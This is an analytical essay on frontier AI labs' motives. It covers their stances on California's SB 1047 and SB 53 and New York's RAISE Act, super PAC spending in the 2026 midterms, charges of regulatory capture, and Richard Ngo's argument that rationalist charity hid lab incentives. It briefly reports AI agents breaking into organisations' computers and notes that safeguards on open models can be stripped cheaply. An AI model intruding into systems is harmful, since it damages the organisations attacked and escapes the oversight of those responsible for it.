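The labs' differing positions on the bill count against the simple version of conflict theory. The bill would have applied to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all four had promised to publish safety frameworks of the kind it required. Anthropic ended up mildly in favour and OpenAI opposed, while Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also training very large models, said California should probably pass the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking the governor to approve it.

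A conflict theorist can explain each of these positions. Anthropic markets itself as the careful lab, so a law that required every lab to be as careful would cost it least, and Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. But if Anthropic had opposed the bill, the same theorist could have said that audits are a bigger burden for a small company than for Google.

How much a company should fear liability also depends on how dangerous it thinks its product is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion in damages. If the annual chance of one is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $100,000 a year, which is negligible for a frontier lab. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $100 million a year. Anthropic noted in July that honest sceptics could ignore risks they didn't believe in, at their own peril. People who call catastrophe science fiction but fight hard against liability for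 one must either be worried about something else, such as the cost of audits, mistaken juries or stricter laws later, or think the danger is greater than they say.

LessWrong's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* tries to list every belief that could lead someone to oppose the bill: that there are no significant near-term risks, that companies shouldn't be liable for them, that there is a better alternative, or that the bill won't work. The list helps show where someone disagrees, but it leaves out the most ordinary reason for opposing a law, which is the belief that its drawbacks would outweigh its small benefits.

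*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) took the conflict theorist's view that leading AI companies support regulation in general but oppose attempts to regulate them. This describes OpenAI's position better than that of Anthropic, which wrote a favourable letter about the bill. However, Anthropic did so only after legislators had removed much of what it disliked, and it did not ask the governor to sign.

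### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. a16z had made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would cover small companies. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in risky settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

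Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice on regulating frontier models. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that drew on the group's report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies with revenue above $500 million a year have to disclose more than smaller ones, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

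SB 53, which Newsom signed, also concentrates on the largest models, which was his main stated reason for rejecting SB 1047. He may have learned something from the experts, and a disclosure law does less harm if it draws the line in the wrong place. But SB 53 left out the parts of SB 1047 that would have cost companies the most. It doesn't make developers liable for catastrophes, and Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before passing it. The lower cost probably mattered more to Newsom than his veto message suggests. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* makes the same judgement in its title.

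Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI development wouldn't pause until Washington acted. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill and asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they already met federal or European standards. An a16z executive claimed that many state AI bills risked violating constitutional limits on states' power to regulate interstate trade.

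By the time New York settled the final terms of the RAISE Act in early 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support for it, though they still wanted a national standard. The law takes effect in January 2027 and closely resembles California's, because New York copied much of the text. This limited the patchwork of state laws that OpenAI had given as its reason for opposing SB 1047. But the burden on OpenAI had also fallen a great deal since 2024, and this explains its change of position at least as well as its stated principle does.

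Anthropic's support for the New York law is a little harder to explain by cost. In 2024 Anthropic complained that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, as Anthropic had wanted, but the New York law requires reports within 72 hours, and Anthropic supported it anyway.

OpenAI's record on state laws so far fits Thane Ruthenis's prediction that a lab will never support a law that would really hold it back. Anthropic's record fits less well, because in August 2024 the company spoke in favor of a bill that still contained mandatory audits and liability for catastrophes.

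### The money in the 2026 midterms

The fight then moved to elections. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It wants one light federal framework to replace state laws. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who favour regulation. Meta also started a super PAC, partly to resist state laws (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

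Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) examined federal filings to identify who was paying. The election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), which was published when two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
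|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often mainly because many ran in safe seats. The contest that drew the most attention was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. In November, Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, as did Manny Rutinel, who had written Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future also backed Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, normally a safe state for her party.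 NDTV Profit says Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on her. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the total at $4.8 million and attributes it to a closely linked super PAC.

In one of its first advertisements, Leading the Future supported Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "Trump conservative" who would promote investment in American technology. The advertisement never mentioned AI. Someone who thinks voters are mistaken about AI would want to explain AI to them. Leading the Future seems to have wanted their votes whether or not it explained AI, which fits how Alexander came to describe conflict theorists after hearing from his readers.

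The donations are harder to interpret. If a law would cut the value of someone's $10 billion stake in a frontier lab by 1%, a $25 million donation against it pays for itself only if it makes the law 25 percentage points less likely to pass. If the law would cut the value by 10%, the donation needs to lower the chance by only 2.5 points. So a purely selfish donor would have to expect a large loss from the law, or want something else for his money, such as the president's goodwill. Andreessen and Brockman may also believe what they say about the harm of slowing AI down.

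Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew the second donation after OpenAI's employees protested the campaign against Bores. Many of those employees own shares in OpenAI, so a simple theory of material interest would predict that they'd welcome his gift. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, also said he wouldn't give again.

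Anthropic spent $40 million to help elect people who wanted to regulate it, which is unusual for a company. But the sum was only about 0.05% of what it raised when it listed its shares, far too little to be a costly signal by itself. The Trump administration's hostility may have hurt it more.

### Is Anthropic trying to capture its regulators?

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was deeply afraid of what AI might become.

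Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He said it made no sense for Anthropic to harm startups because they were among its most important customers, and that the company would prefer a single federal standard.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition Anthropic is engaged in capture, but so are a16z and everyone else who lobbies. Sacks clearly meant the narrower charge that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from competition.

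Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) explains that if every AI company had to run expensive safety tests and employ a large compliance team, established labs could easily afford it and small ones couldn't. For example, a compliance bill of $5 million is a quarter of the revenue of a startup that earns $20 million a year, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion. A company trying to keep out rivals should therefore want the rules to apply to everyone. It should also want developers to need a licence from a powerful agency that could refuse it.

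The California bills contained few measures that would keep out competitors. SB 1047 required no licence and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. Anthropic asked legislators to drop the proposed agency from the bill and to let officials raise the bill's thresholds over time, so that fewer companies would have to comply. A company that wanted to use regulation to block competitors would be unlikely to make these requests.

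The best argument for Sacks concerns open-source models. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous one was careless. If SB 1047 had made companies like Meta reluctant to release their best models, startups that build on free models would have suffered even though the bill didn't apply to them, and Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would have gained customers. The argument is much weaker against SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a month before Sacks accused it, because that law doesn't create the same liability.

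Capture can also keep regulation weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture might look like in the United States. The experts mainly worried that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen said companies gained influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are the opinions of a small group and don't measure how much influence companies have. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge worry in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use their own safety tests and standards to steer governments towards letting them regulate themselves.

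*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of central AI regulation but doubts that technology companies will use it to shut out competitors, because they have rarely lobbied for such protection in recent decades. It suggests pressure for protection might instead come from teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens.

If capture mostly means weak rules, the term fits Leading the Future's campaign to override state laws better than Anthropic's campaign to defend them. It still partly fits Anthropic, which persuaded legislators to weaken SB 1047's enforcement and, according to Vox, helped write the California and New York laws. A company that helps write a law based on its own safety policy can be sure that it will be able to comply.

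Sacks also accused the company of deliberately spreading fear. But Amodei's fears predate his financial interest in them. He was close to the effective altruism movement in the mid-2010s, and he left OpenAI in 2020 because he thought it was putting speed ahead of safety. He may well be wrong about the danger, and his beliefs have since become profitable, but he probably didn't invent them to keep out startups.

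### What the regulators want

Sacks had motives too. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, tried to explain why Sacks attacked AI safety advocates so often, when people worried about jobs or children are much more hostile to technology. Leicht thought coalition politics was part of the answer. Many powerful Republicans share those worries, but hardly any belong to the AI safety movement, so Sacks could attack it without starting a fight in his own party. If so, we can learn less about Anthropic from the accusation than about whom Sacks could safely accuse. Leicht added that Sacks had some genuine grievances against the movement.

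Many officials also lack the expertise to judge what they hear. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, policymakers who know this turn to people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the dominant companies. The companies can therefore influence policy without bribing anyone. In December 2025, for example, House Democrats set up a commission to develop expertise on AI "in partnership" with AI companies and others. One of its co-chairs, Valerie Foushee, later won a close primary with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee.

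Officials also want economic growth, especially where the companies pay taxes and employ voters. When the California Governor's Office (2025) announced SB 53, it promised both to protect public safety and to boost innovation. Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, both Democrats from the San Francisco Bay Area, opposed SB 1047 although most of its supporters were also Democrats. They may have sincerely thought the bill would drive companies away. But a politician who represents Silicon Valley hears that argument constantly and would suffer if companies left, so she is likely to find it convincing.

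Many of them also fear that China will overtake America, and the companies encourage this fear. Both a16z and OpenAI told Wiener that his bill would weaken the country's lead. This is a factual claim, and a mistake theorist would want to know how many months shorter the bill would make that lead, but OpenAI gave no estimate.

The federal push against state laws shows how these motives interact. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies have an honest reason to want one set of rules, since complying with fifty is expensive. But someone who only wanted consistency would propose a national rule at the same time as overriding the state ones. Overriding them first leaves companies with fewer rules, and opponents can then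 easily block a replacement because, as Leading the Future's spokesman observed after the midterms, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Leicht predicted in 2025 that donors would find AI harder to influence than cryptocurrency. Few voters care about cryptocurrency, so politicians could please its donors with little political risk, but he expected voters to care more and more about AI. The midterms mostly matched his prediction. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two big networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. On election day, two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then publicly backed state AI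 regulation.

Wiener and Rutinel have shown that writing an AI law can also help a politician's career. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Donations probably weren't why he wrote AI legislation, since he introduced SB 1047 more than a year before Public First existed, and Anthropic first responded publicly by saying it couldn't support the bill.

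On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. They promised to set up internal controls and a board committee and to hire an outside auditor, but no court can enforce these promises. The accord let Trump show worried voters that he was doing something while leaving the companies free to carry on.

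A year earlier, California had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 after years of industry opposition to such requirements. Companies that accept auditors only when the law can't enforce the arrangement are behaving as conflict theory predicts. But AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers that summer, so the companies may have sincerely changed their minds about how useful audits are. Congress could find out by proposing to make the accord's promises compulsory. A lab that intends to keep those promises would take on little beyond what it has already agreed to, and would mainly lose the freedom to stop.

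## Did the rationalist habit of charity hide industry incentives?

Members of the rationalist community were arguing about the dangers of AI long before politicians took an interest in frontier labs. Many of them knew the labs' founders personally, so few people were better placed to notice what the founders wanted. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks the community was too polite to examine the founders' motives.

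Ngo made the charge in August 2026, in *What just happened?*. In his view, the community's strong norms of charity and mistake theory, along with its members' great fear of criticising powerful people in public, kept it from establishing who was engaging in motivated reasoning and who was simply lying. Private doubts didn't solve this, because people tend to keep quiet when they don't know that others share their doubts. He says that Sam Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, got the benefit of the doubt for years while pursuing strategies that would bring them enormous power.

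The charge may be wrong. The community may never have trusted the labs much, or may have trusted them without making bad predictions. It may also have kept quiet for reasons that had little to do with charity.

### How safety researchers helped to build chatbots

Most of Ngo's evidence is a history of alignment research. The field's informal plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. He says the two became almost impossible to tell apart at the three leading labs.

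At OpenAI, Paul Christiano, the most influential alignment researcher of the period, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano hoped this would be a first step towards supervising systems cleverer than people. RLHF also made for a much better product. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred a model trained this way to one more than a hundred times its size. Other researchers built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several people who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

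Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the effort to train much larger language models. Part of his argument was that safety researchers needed a model strong enough to hold a real conversation about human values.

Few people at DeepMind took language models seriously until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and told his new colleagues to catch up, according to a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. In 2020 Irving and a colleague started DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. The paper about Sparrow presented the work as alignment research, but Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that building a real chatbot required this kind of training.

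In its first paper, Anthropic said it was time to tackle alignment directly. To do so, the company had to build the system it wanted to align, so it created Claude's predecessor, a general assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. By the end of 2022 all three companies had a chatbot, and people who had entered the field to prevent a catastrophe had helped build each one.

That is good evidence that safety research sped up AI. It is weaker evidence that anybody was insincere, and Ngo says he doesn't know which of the Anthropic authors were insincere. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, replied that the overlap is basically inevitable. Many of the faults customers notice in a chatbot are alignment faults, so fixing them also makes the product more valuable.

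We can learn more from cases where people's actions didn't match their stated reasons. Some researchers argued that language models were a safer route to human-level AI than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Researchers at all three labs then used reinforcement learning to finish training their language models. Ngo considers this significant evidence that the argument was insincere. But someone could reasonably fear a system trained entirely by trial and error and be much less worried about a language model that gets a short period of such training at the end.

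The evidence against Altman is stronger. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would be safer because of a "compute overhang". If chips piled up while AI software lagged behind, then after a later discovery developers could suddenly make AI far more capable by using them all at once, so it was better to use the chips as they arrived. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the overhang, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. A commenter who worked at OpenAI at the time recalls calling the overhang argument a terrible idea, and then saying "I told you so" when the company's investment in chips became known.

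The two plans are hard to reconcile, so anyone who heard both had good reason to stop taking Altman's explanations at face value. But they don't prove he lied, since motivated reasoning could have led him to hold each view sincerely.

### A downvote and a retraction

Ngo includes himself in the charge. While writing the essay, he reread an old post by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. When he heard Altman's argument about chips, he flinched from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman at his word.

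These confessions support only part of the charge. Ngo downvoted the post because he was afraid of losing an ally, not because he had considered OpenAI's motives and found them honest. Someone with that fear can follow all the norms of charity in public without feeling charitable.

When writing *What just happened?*, Ngo partly set aside the norms of charity and stopped treating people's stated motives as authoritative. This led him into at least one error, about a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers add data and computing power. The paper helped convince other researchers that much more capable AI was possible. Ngo wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even a paper that would speed up AI so directly.

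One reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the findings for about six months. Another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo admitted that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's roles as team leader and the paper's senior author. He still suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei, but he withdrew the claim.

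### What people wrote before ChatGPT

If mistake theory was the community's default, it should appear in what members wrote about the labs before they knew how things would turn out.

Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI in December 2015, within days of its launch. The founders planned to share their research widely so that no single company would control AI. Alexander thought this would help careless developers as much as careful ones. His criticism was serious, but he argued as a mistake theorist, because he assumed that the founders wanted AI to go well.

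In 2017 Ben Hoffman, another writer in the community, argued that OpenAI was making humanity less safe. Ngo thinks the comments on Hoffman's post show how deeply the community resisted challenging power, and he knows of very few other discussions of the subject before ChatGPT. Some readers may have had good reasons to disagree with Hoffman, so their disagreement wasn't necessarily a sign of excessive charity. The lack of further discussion is harder to excuse, because the community wrote so much about other AI topics.

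By 2022 readers often asked Alexander why people who feared AI didn't fight the companies that were building it. He agreed that it looked odd, as if Greenpeace and Exxon belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. People worried about safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but he expected little from their ideals. He didn't know whether DeepMind's ideals still had any influence now that Google owned the company, and he thought Anthropic would probably eventually build what it had warned about.

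All the same, he advised the community to keep what he called a sort of alliance with the companies. A campaign to shame them would do the most harm to those capable of feeling shame, and less careful firms would take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. (He made up the dates.)

Under the alliance, the companies also paid for safety teams that did good work and let them use the latest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly positive about safety, and Alexander feared that fighting their employers would make these researchers see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might even help draft regulation. As "a sort-of-libertarian", he hated the idea of rules that let only three big companies do advanced research, but he would accept them if they made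 those companies go slowly.

These are reasons for bargaining, and they would make sense to someone who thought lab leaders cared mainly about power, as long as the leaders still found it useful to keep safety researchers on their side. Alexander was fairly cynical about the labs, but his rule was to cooperate with them, so anyone who judged him only by that rule would have thought he was naive.

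His bargain still depended on an estimate of the labs' character. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence built in 2040 has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if a friendly lab builds it and a 40% chance if a careless lab does. If each further year of safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk, the careless lab's risk falls to about 33% by 2044. The friendly lab is then the better choice, even if it finishes four years sooner. But if the friendly lab's true risk is 35%, it would be safer to slow it down and let the careless lab win in 2044. Charity could have done real damage here, because a slight overestimate of how careful one's allies are can turn a good bargain into a bad one.

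Posting on the EA Forum as Scott Siskind, Alexander estimated that the bargain meant losing one to five years. In return, most big AI companies had alignment teams and chief executives who were at least mildly concerned. He didn't know whether this was a good trade, but he didn't understand why others were so sure it wasn't. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra years, when there was nothing yet for politicians to pause.

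One of Ngo's readers replied that companies have to deal with obvious faults sooner or later, because these cause scandals and annoy customers, so solving them early gains little time. The reader said the extra years would have gone to less visible problems that nobody pays to solve, and conceded that much of that work might have been useless, though some of it might have succeeded.

### Which predictions went wrong

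Alexander's low expectations of Anthropic have held up well, since three and a half years later the company dropped its pledge to pause. Christiano's record is mixed.

In early 2023 Christiano defended his earlier work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF wasn't very important commercially because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. A reader found this very confusing so soon after the success of ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, with RLHF deserving most of the credit. Ngo sides with the reader, and thinks it suspicious that Christiano didn't mention OpenAI's own result about the much smaller model. Ngo later acknowledged that this result may exaggerate the effect, because OpenAI had trained the model to please its raters.

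In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the same reader remembered Christiano arguing beforehand that RLHF was unlikely to matter so much, because if it were that valuable, people who wanted more capable AI would already be working on it. The reader wanted to "call you out on that" but admitted that the memory might be wrong.

If the memory is right, Christiano's forecast was a bad one, but charity didn't cause the mistake. He trusted commercial researchers to find anything profitable, and a conflict theorist might do the same. The exchange is also evidence against Ngo's claim that nobody would criticise leading figures in public, but only weak evidence, because it was mild and came after ChatGPT.

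Christiano did better on other questions. Ngo credits him with predicting that AI would improve gradually, and that developers could get close to human-level AI without fundamentally new insights into intelligence. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the community's founders and a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, had praised an early paper that applied RLHF to language models, because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down under too much pressure and had measured when it did. When a commenter pointed out this praise, Ngo said it moved him a bit towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

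The overhang argument is the most likely example of an idea that survived because people were too polite to attack it. Ngo thinks its supporters could use it to excuse speeding up almost anything. A researcher who wanted to work on software could assume that chips would limit progress later, and someone who wanted to invest in chips could assume that something else would.

One reader replied that he had misunderstood the overhang argument. Its supporters never denied that work done now would bring dangerous AI sooner. They claimed that progress would be slower once AI became dangerous, because the world would have fewer chips at that earlier date, and that this would leave more time when it mattered most. Another reader answered that AI may well start to improve itself just as spending on chips is rising fastest, so the attempt to use up the overhang had come at close to the worst possible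 time.

Ngo asked for a written version of the argument so that he could address its strongest form. Its defender didn't know of a great one, but thought Christiano's posts were probably the best available. People had partly justified their work at the labs with an argument that nobody had set out properly, and a less charitable community would probably have demanded a proper written version.

It is harder to say whether the whole strategy failed. Marks told Ngo that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, and that he would rethink his career if somebody showed that those choices had made things worse. But he could imagine a much worse outcome. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can monitor. Ngo attributed most of the good news to luck. He wasn't confident that speeding up AI was bad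 for the world, and said that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. But he was sure that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power. Several readers objected that he couldn't accuse people of this without first showing that they had done more harm than good.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

The community's many ties to the labs would have discouraged criticism whatever its norms. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the work on AI risk, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic.

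Members of the community also invested in the labs. Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, and Alexander wrote that most of it came from rationalists and effective altruists who found the company's talk of safety convincing. Ngo gives the more recent example of Situational Awareness, an investment fund started by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. Ngo says the fund put $400 million into removing a bottleneck in chip production. A reader thought it unfair to blame safety advocates for a man who openly wants America to build AI faster. Another replied that the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, had once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

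Researchers who needed grants also had reason to be cautious. One critic of Open Philanthropy wrote that the foundation would never ask anyone to keep quiet, but that people who didn't take the hint would get less and less funding. The critic thought the foundation had stopped minding attacks on OpenAI after the fight over Altman's dismissal, but that attacks on Anthropic were still slightly risky. This is one person's impression, and such cases would be hard to document. In a discussion on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a commenter said some effective altruists would hesitate even to point out a conflict of interest in public, for fear of looking like troublemakers. One of Ngo's readers expects the problem to grow, writing that if Anthropic gives away $5 billion, much of it will go to people who already have status or who wine and dine the donors.

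Employees also had to follow company rules about what to say. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that researchers asked about extinction were supposed to answer that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Changing this took months of internal lobbying. The commenter blamed middle managers who worried about the company's reputation and didn't understand the technology well.

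Many people also thought that advanced AI was coming whatever they did, because someone else would build it. Ngo thinks the ChatGPT team probably justified its launch this way, though he doesn't clearly remember. He points out that the someone else was probably a team at DeepMind or Anthropic, whose members also cared about alignment and were telling themselves the same thing.

Suppose that whenever one of the three teams held back, the other two would have released a similar product within three months. Each team could truthfully say that its own restraint would delay things by only three months. If all three had held back, the delay might have been two years, which is roughly how much time some of Ngo's readers think was at stake. One reader put the community's total effect on the speed of AI at two to four years at most. The teams could reason this way without thinking well of one another.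 Distrusting a rival makes it easier to believe that the rival will go ahead, so more suspicion between the labs might have made the problem worse.

Another of Ngo's readers suggested that many safety researchers simply like AI. LessWrong grew out of the transhumanist movement, whose members hoped superintelligence would cure death, and these researchers tend to get excited about each new AI ability. The reader observed that critics in AI ethics, who mostly dislike the technology, hadn't accidentally helped to build it.

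Ngo's account of the cause changed somewhat during the discussion, and charity is only one part of his later explanation. His best guess became that people had relied on adding up the effects of each small decision on the world, a kind of reasoning that is easy to distort, and that the community's dislike of conflict had made this worse.

### People who kept their distance

One way to separate the effect of charity from the effect of these ties is to look at people who had one without the other.

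MIRI shared the community's norms but depended much less on the labs. It wasn't opposed to building advanced AI in principle, and Ngo believes it once hoped to do so itself. But it stopped publishing most of its research because it worried about helping to make AI more capable, and in 2023 its co-founder Yudkowsky called in Time magazine for a halt to the largest training runs. Ngo counts both among the exceptions to his charge, along with the groups that campaign for a pause. Another exception is Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who noticed that language models reason better when they write out their steps, more than a year before this became widely known. Ngo understands that she didn't publicise it because she feared it would speed up AI. He remarks that the people who made these sacrifices were outsiders with few resources.

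His readers disagreed about how the community treats such people. One complained that it admires lab employees and ignores researchers like Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents and has stayed away from the labs. Oliver Habryka replied that in his circle a job at a lab seriously damages a person's reputation, and that he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to a private event than a former lab employee. A third reader thought they were describing different groups. This reader said that working at a lab counts heavily against you around LessWrong and MIRI, but that lab employees seem to be the experts among professional effective altruists and have plenty of money.

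The people around LessWrong wrote the most about the principle of charity, yet they seem to have been the least deferential. That suggests the silence owed more to money and careers than to charity, although these are impressions from 2026 and attitudes may have been different in 2018.

Hoffman's experience doesn't fit either explanation neatly. He criticised OpenAI early, and Ngo agrees that the wider community has hardly noticed him. But some of his collaborators received money from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, in recognition of their contributions.

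### Whether to presume good faith

Ngo wants the community to assume by default, as it does not now, that people are rationalising when they justify their work with uncheckable claims about what would have happened without them. He would make an exception for those who have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticising a boss whose strategy they thought harmful. This comes close to reversing the principle of charity, since speakers would have to earn the presumption of good faith.

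One reader accepted that rationalisation is probably common but still preferred a community in which people honestly try to compare the effects of different choices. A norm strict enough to stop all rationalisation would also rule out many good plans. Another reader thought that Ngo was blaming motivated reasoning for ordinary disagreements. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research has less reason to fear more capable systems, and may expect this for good or bad reasons.

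Marks defended something close to the old norm. He tries to write in public only about technical questions he understands, and he avoids denouncing or cheering for groups, so that readers can take his words at face value. He has found Anthropic's leaders reasonable when safety staff make requests, but he added that if they had tricked him into thinking so, they would probably trick others too. He advised anyone considering a job at a lab to consult thoughtful people who don't work at one.

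Another commenter suspected that Ngo was following incentives as well, since his attacks on the community had won him a lot of approval there. Ngo had already conceded in another reply that he was recommending sacrifices after gaining money and prestige from OpenAI, and that this should make people more sceptical of his advice.

### A test without hindsight

Everyone in this argument now knows that ChatGPT succeeded and that Anthropic dropped its pledge, so a critic who looks for early warnings will find the ones that came true. A fair test would take a random sample of what rationalists wrote about the labs before November 2022 and ask readers to judge whether each writer took the labs' stated motives at face value. The readers would not know who wrote each passage or what happened later.

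The sample would need to contain scorable predictions, and it should include promises that the labs kept, so that a blanket cynic doesn't win automatically. Suppose the labs broke six promises out of ten. A common scoring method squares the gap between each forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave every promise a 60% chance of being broken would do best, with an average of 0.24, followed by a cynic who always said 80%, with 0.28, and a trusting forecaster who always said 30%, with 0.33.

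The test would also have to compare the community with outsiders, such as journalists, technology investors and academics in AI ethics. If outsiders were equally slow to doubt Altman, the community's norms can't explain much. The test could help separate charity from self-interest by comparing members who had jobs, grants or shares connected to the labs with members who had none.

Public writing would still be a poor guide to what people believed. Somebody who praised OpenAI in 2019 may have trusted its leaders, feared them, or wanted to keep them talking to safety researchers. Private messages from the time could sometimes show which, if their owners agreed to release them. In other cases there may be no record of the motive. Ngo left no explanation for his downvote, and he had forgotten about it until he looked up the post.

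## What trust and suspicion each cost

Regulators, journalists and employees usually don't know what a frontier lab's leaders privately think, but they have to decide how far to trust the lab. The best choice depends on how likely the lab is to keep its word and how much harm misplaced trust or misplaced suspicion would do.

### Trust, distrust or check

Suppose a lab promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and let *q* be the chance that it keeps the promise. If a regulator trusts the lab and it breaks its promise, her error costs 10. If she distrusts a lab that would have kept its promise, her error costs 3, perhaps because she imposes a useless rule or turns an ally into an opponent. Being right costs nothing. (All these numbers are invented.) On average, trust costs 10(1 − *q*) and distrust costs 3*q*, so trust is better only if

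10(1 − *q*) < 3*q*,

which holds when *q* is above 10/13, or about 77%. If the lab has a 70% chance of keeping its promise, she should distrust it, even though it will probably turn out to be honest.

Now suppose she can also check what the lab is doing, which costs 1 whatever she finds.

| Chance that the lab keeps its promise | Cost of trust | Cost of distrust | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
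| 20% | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
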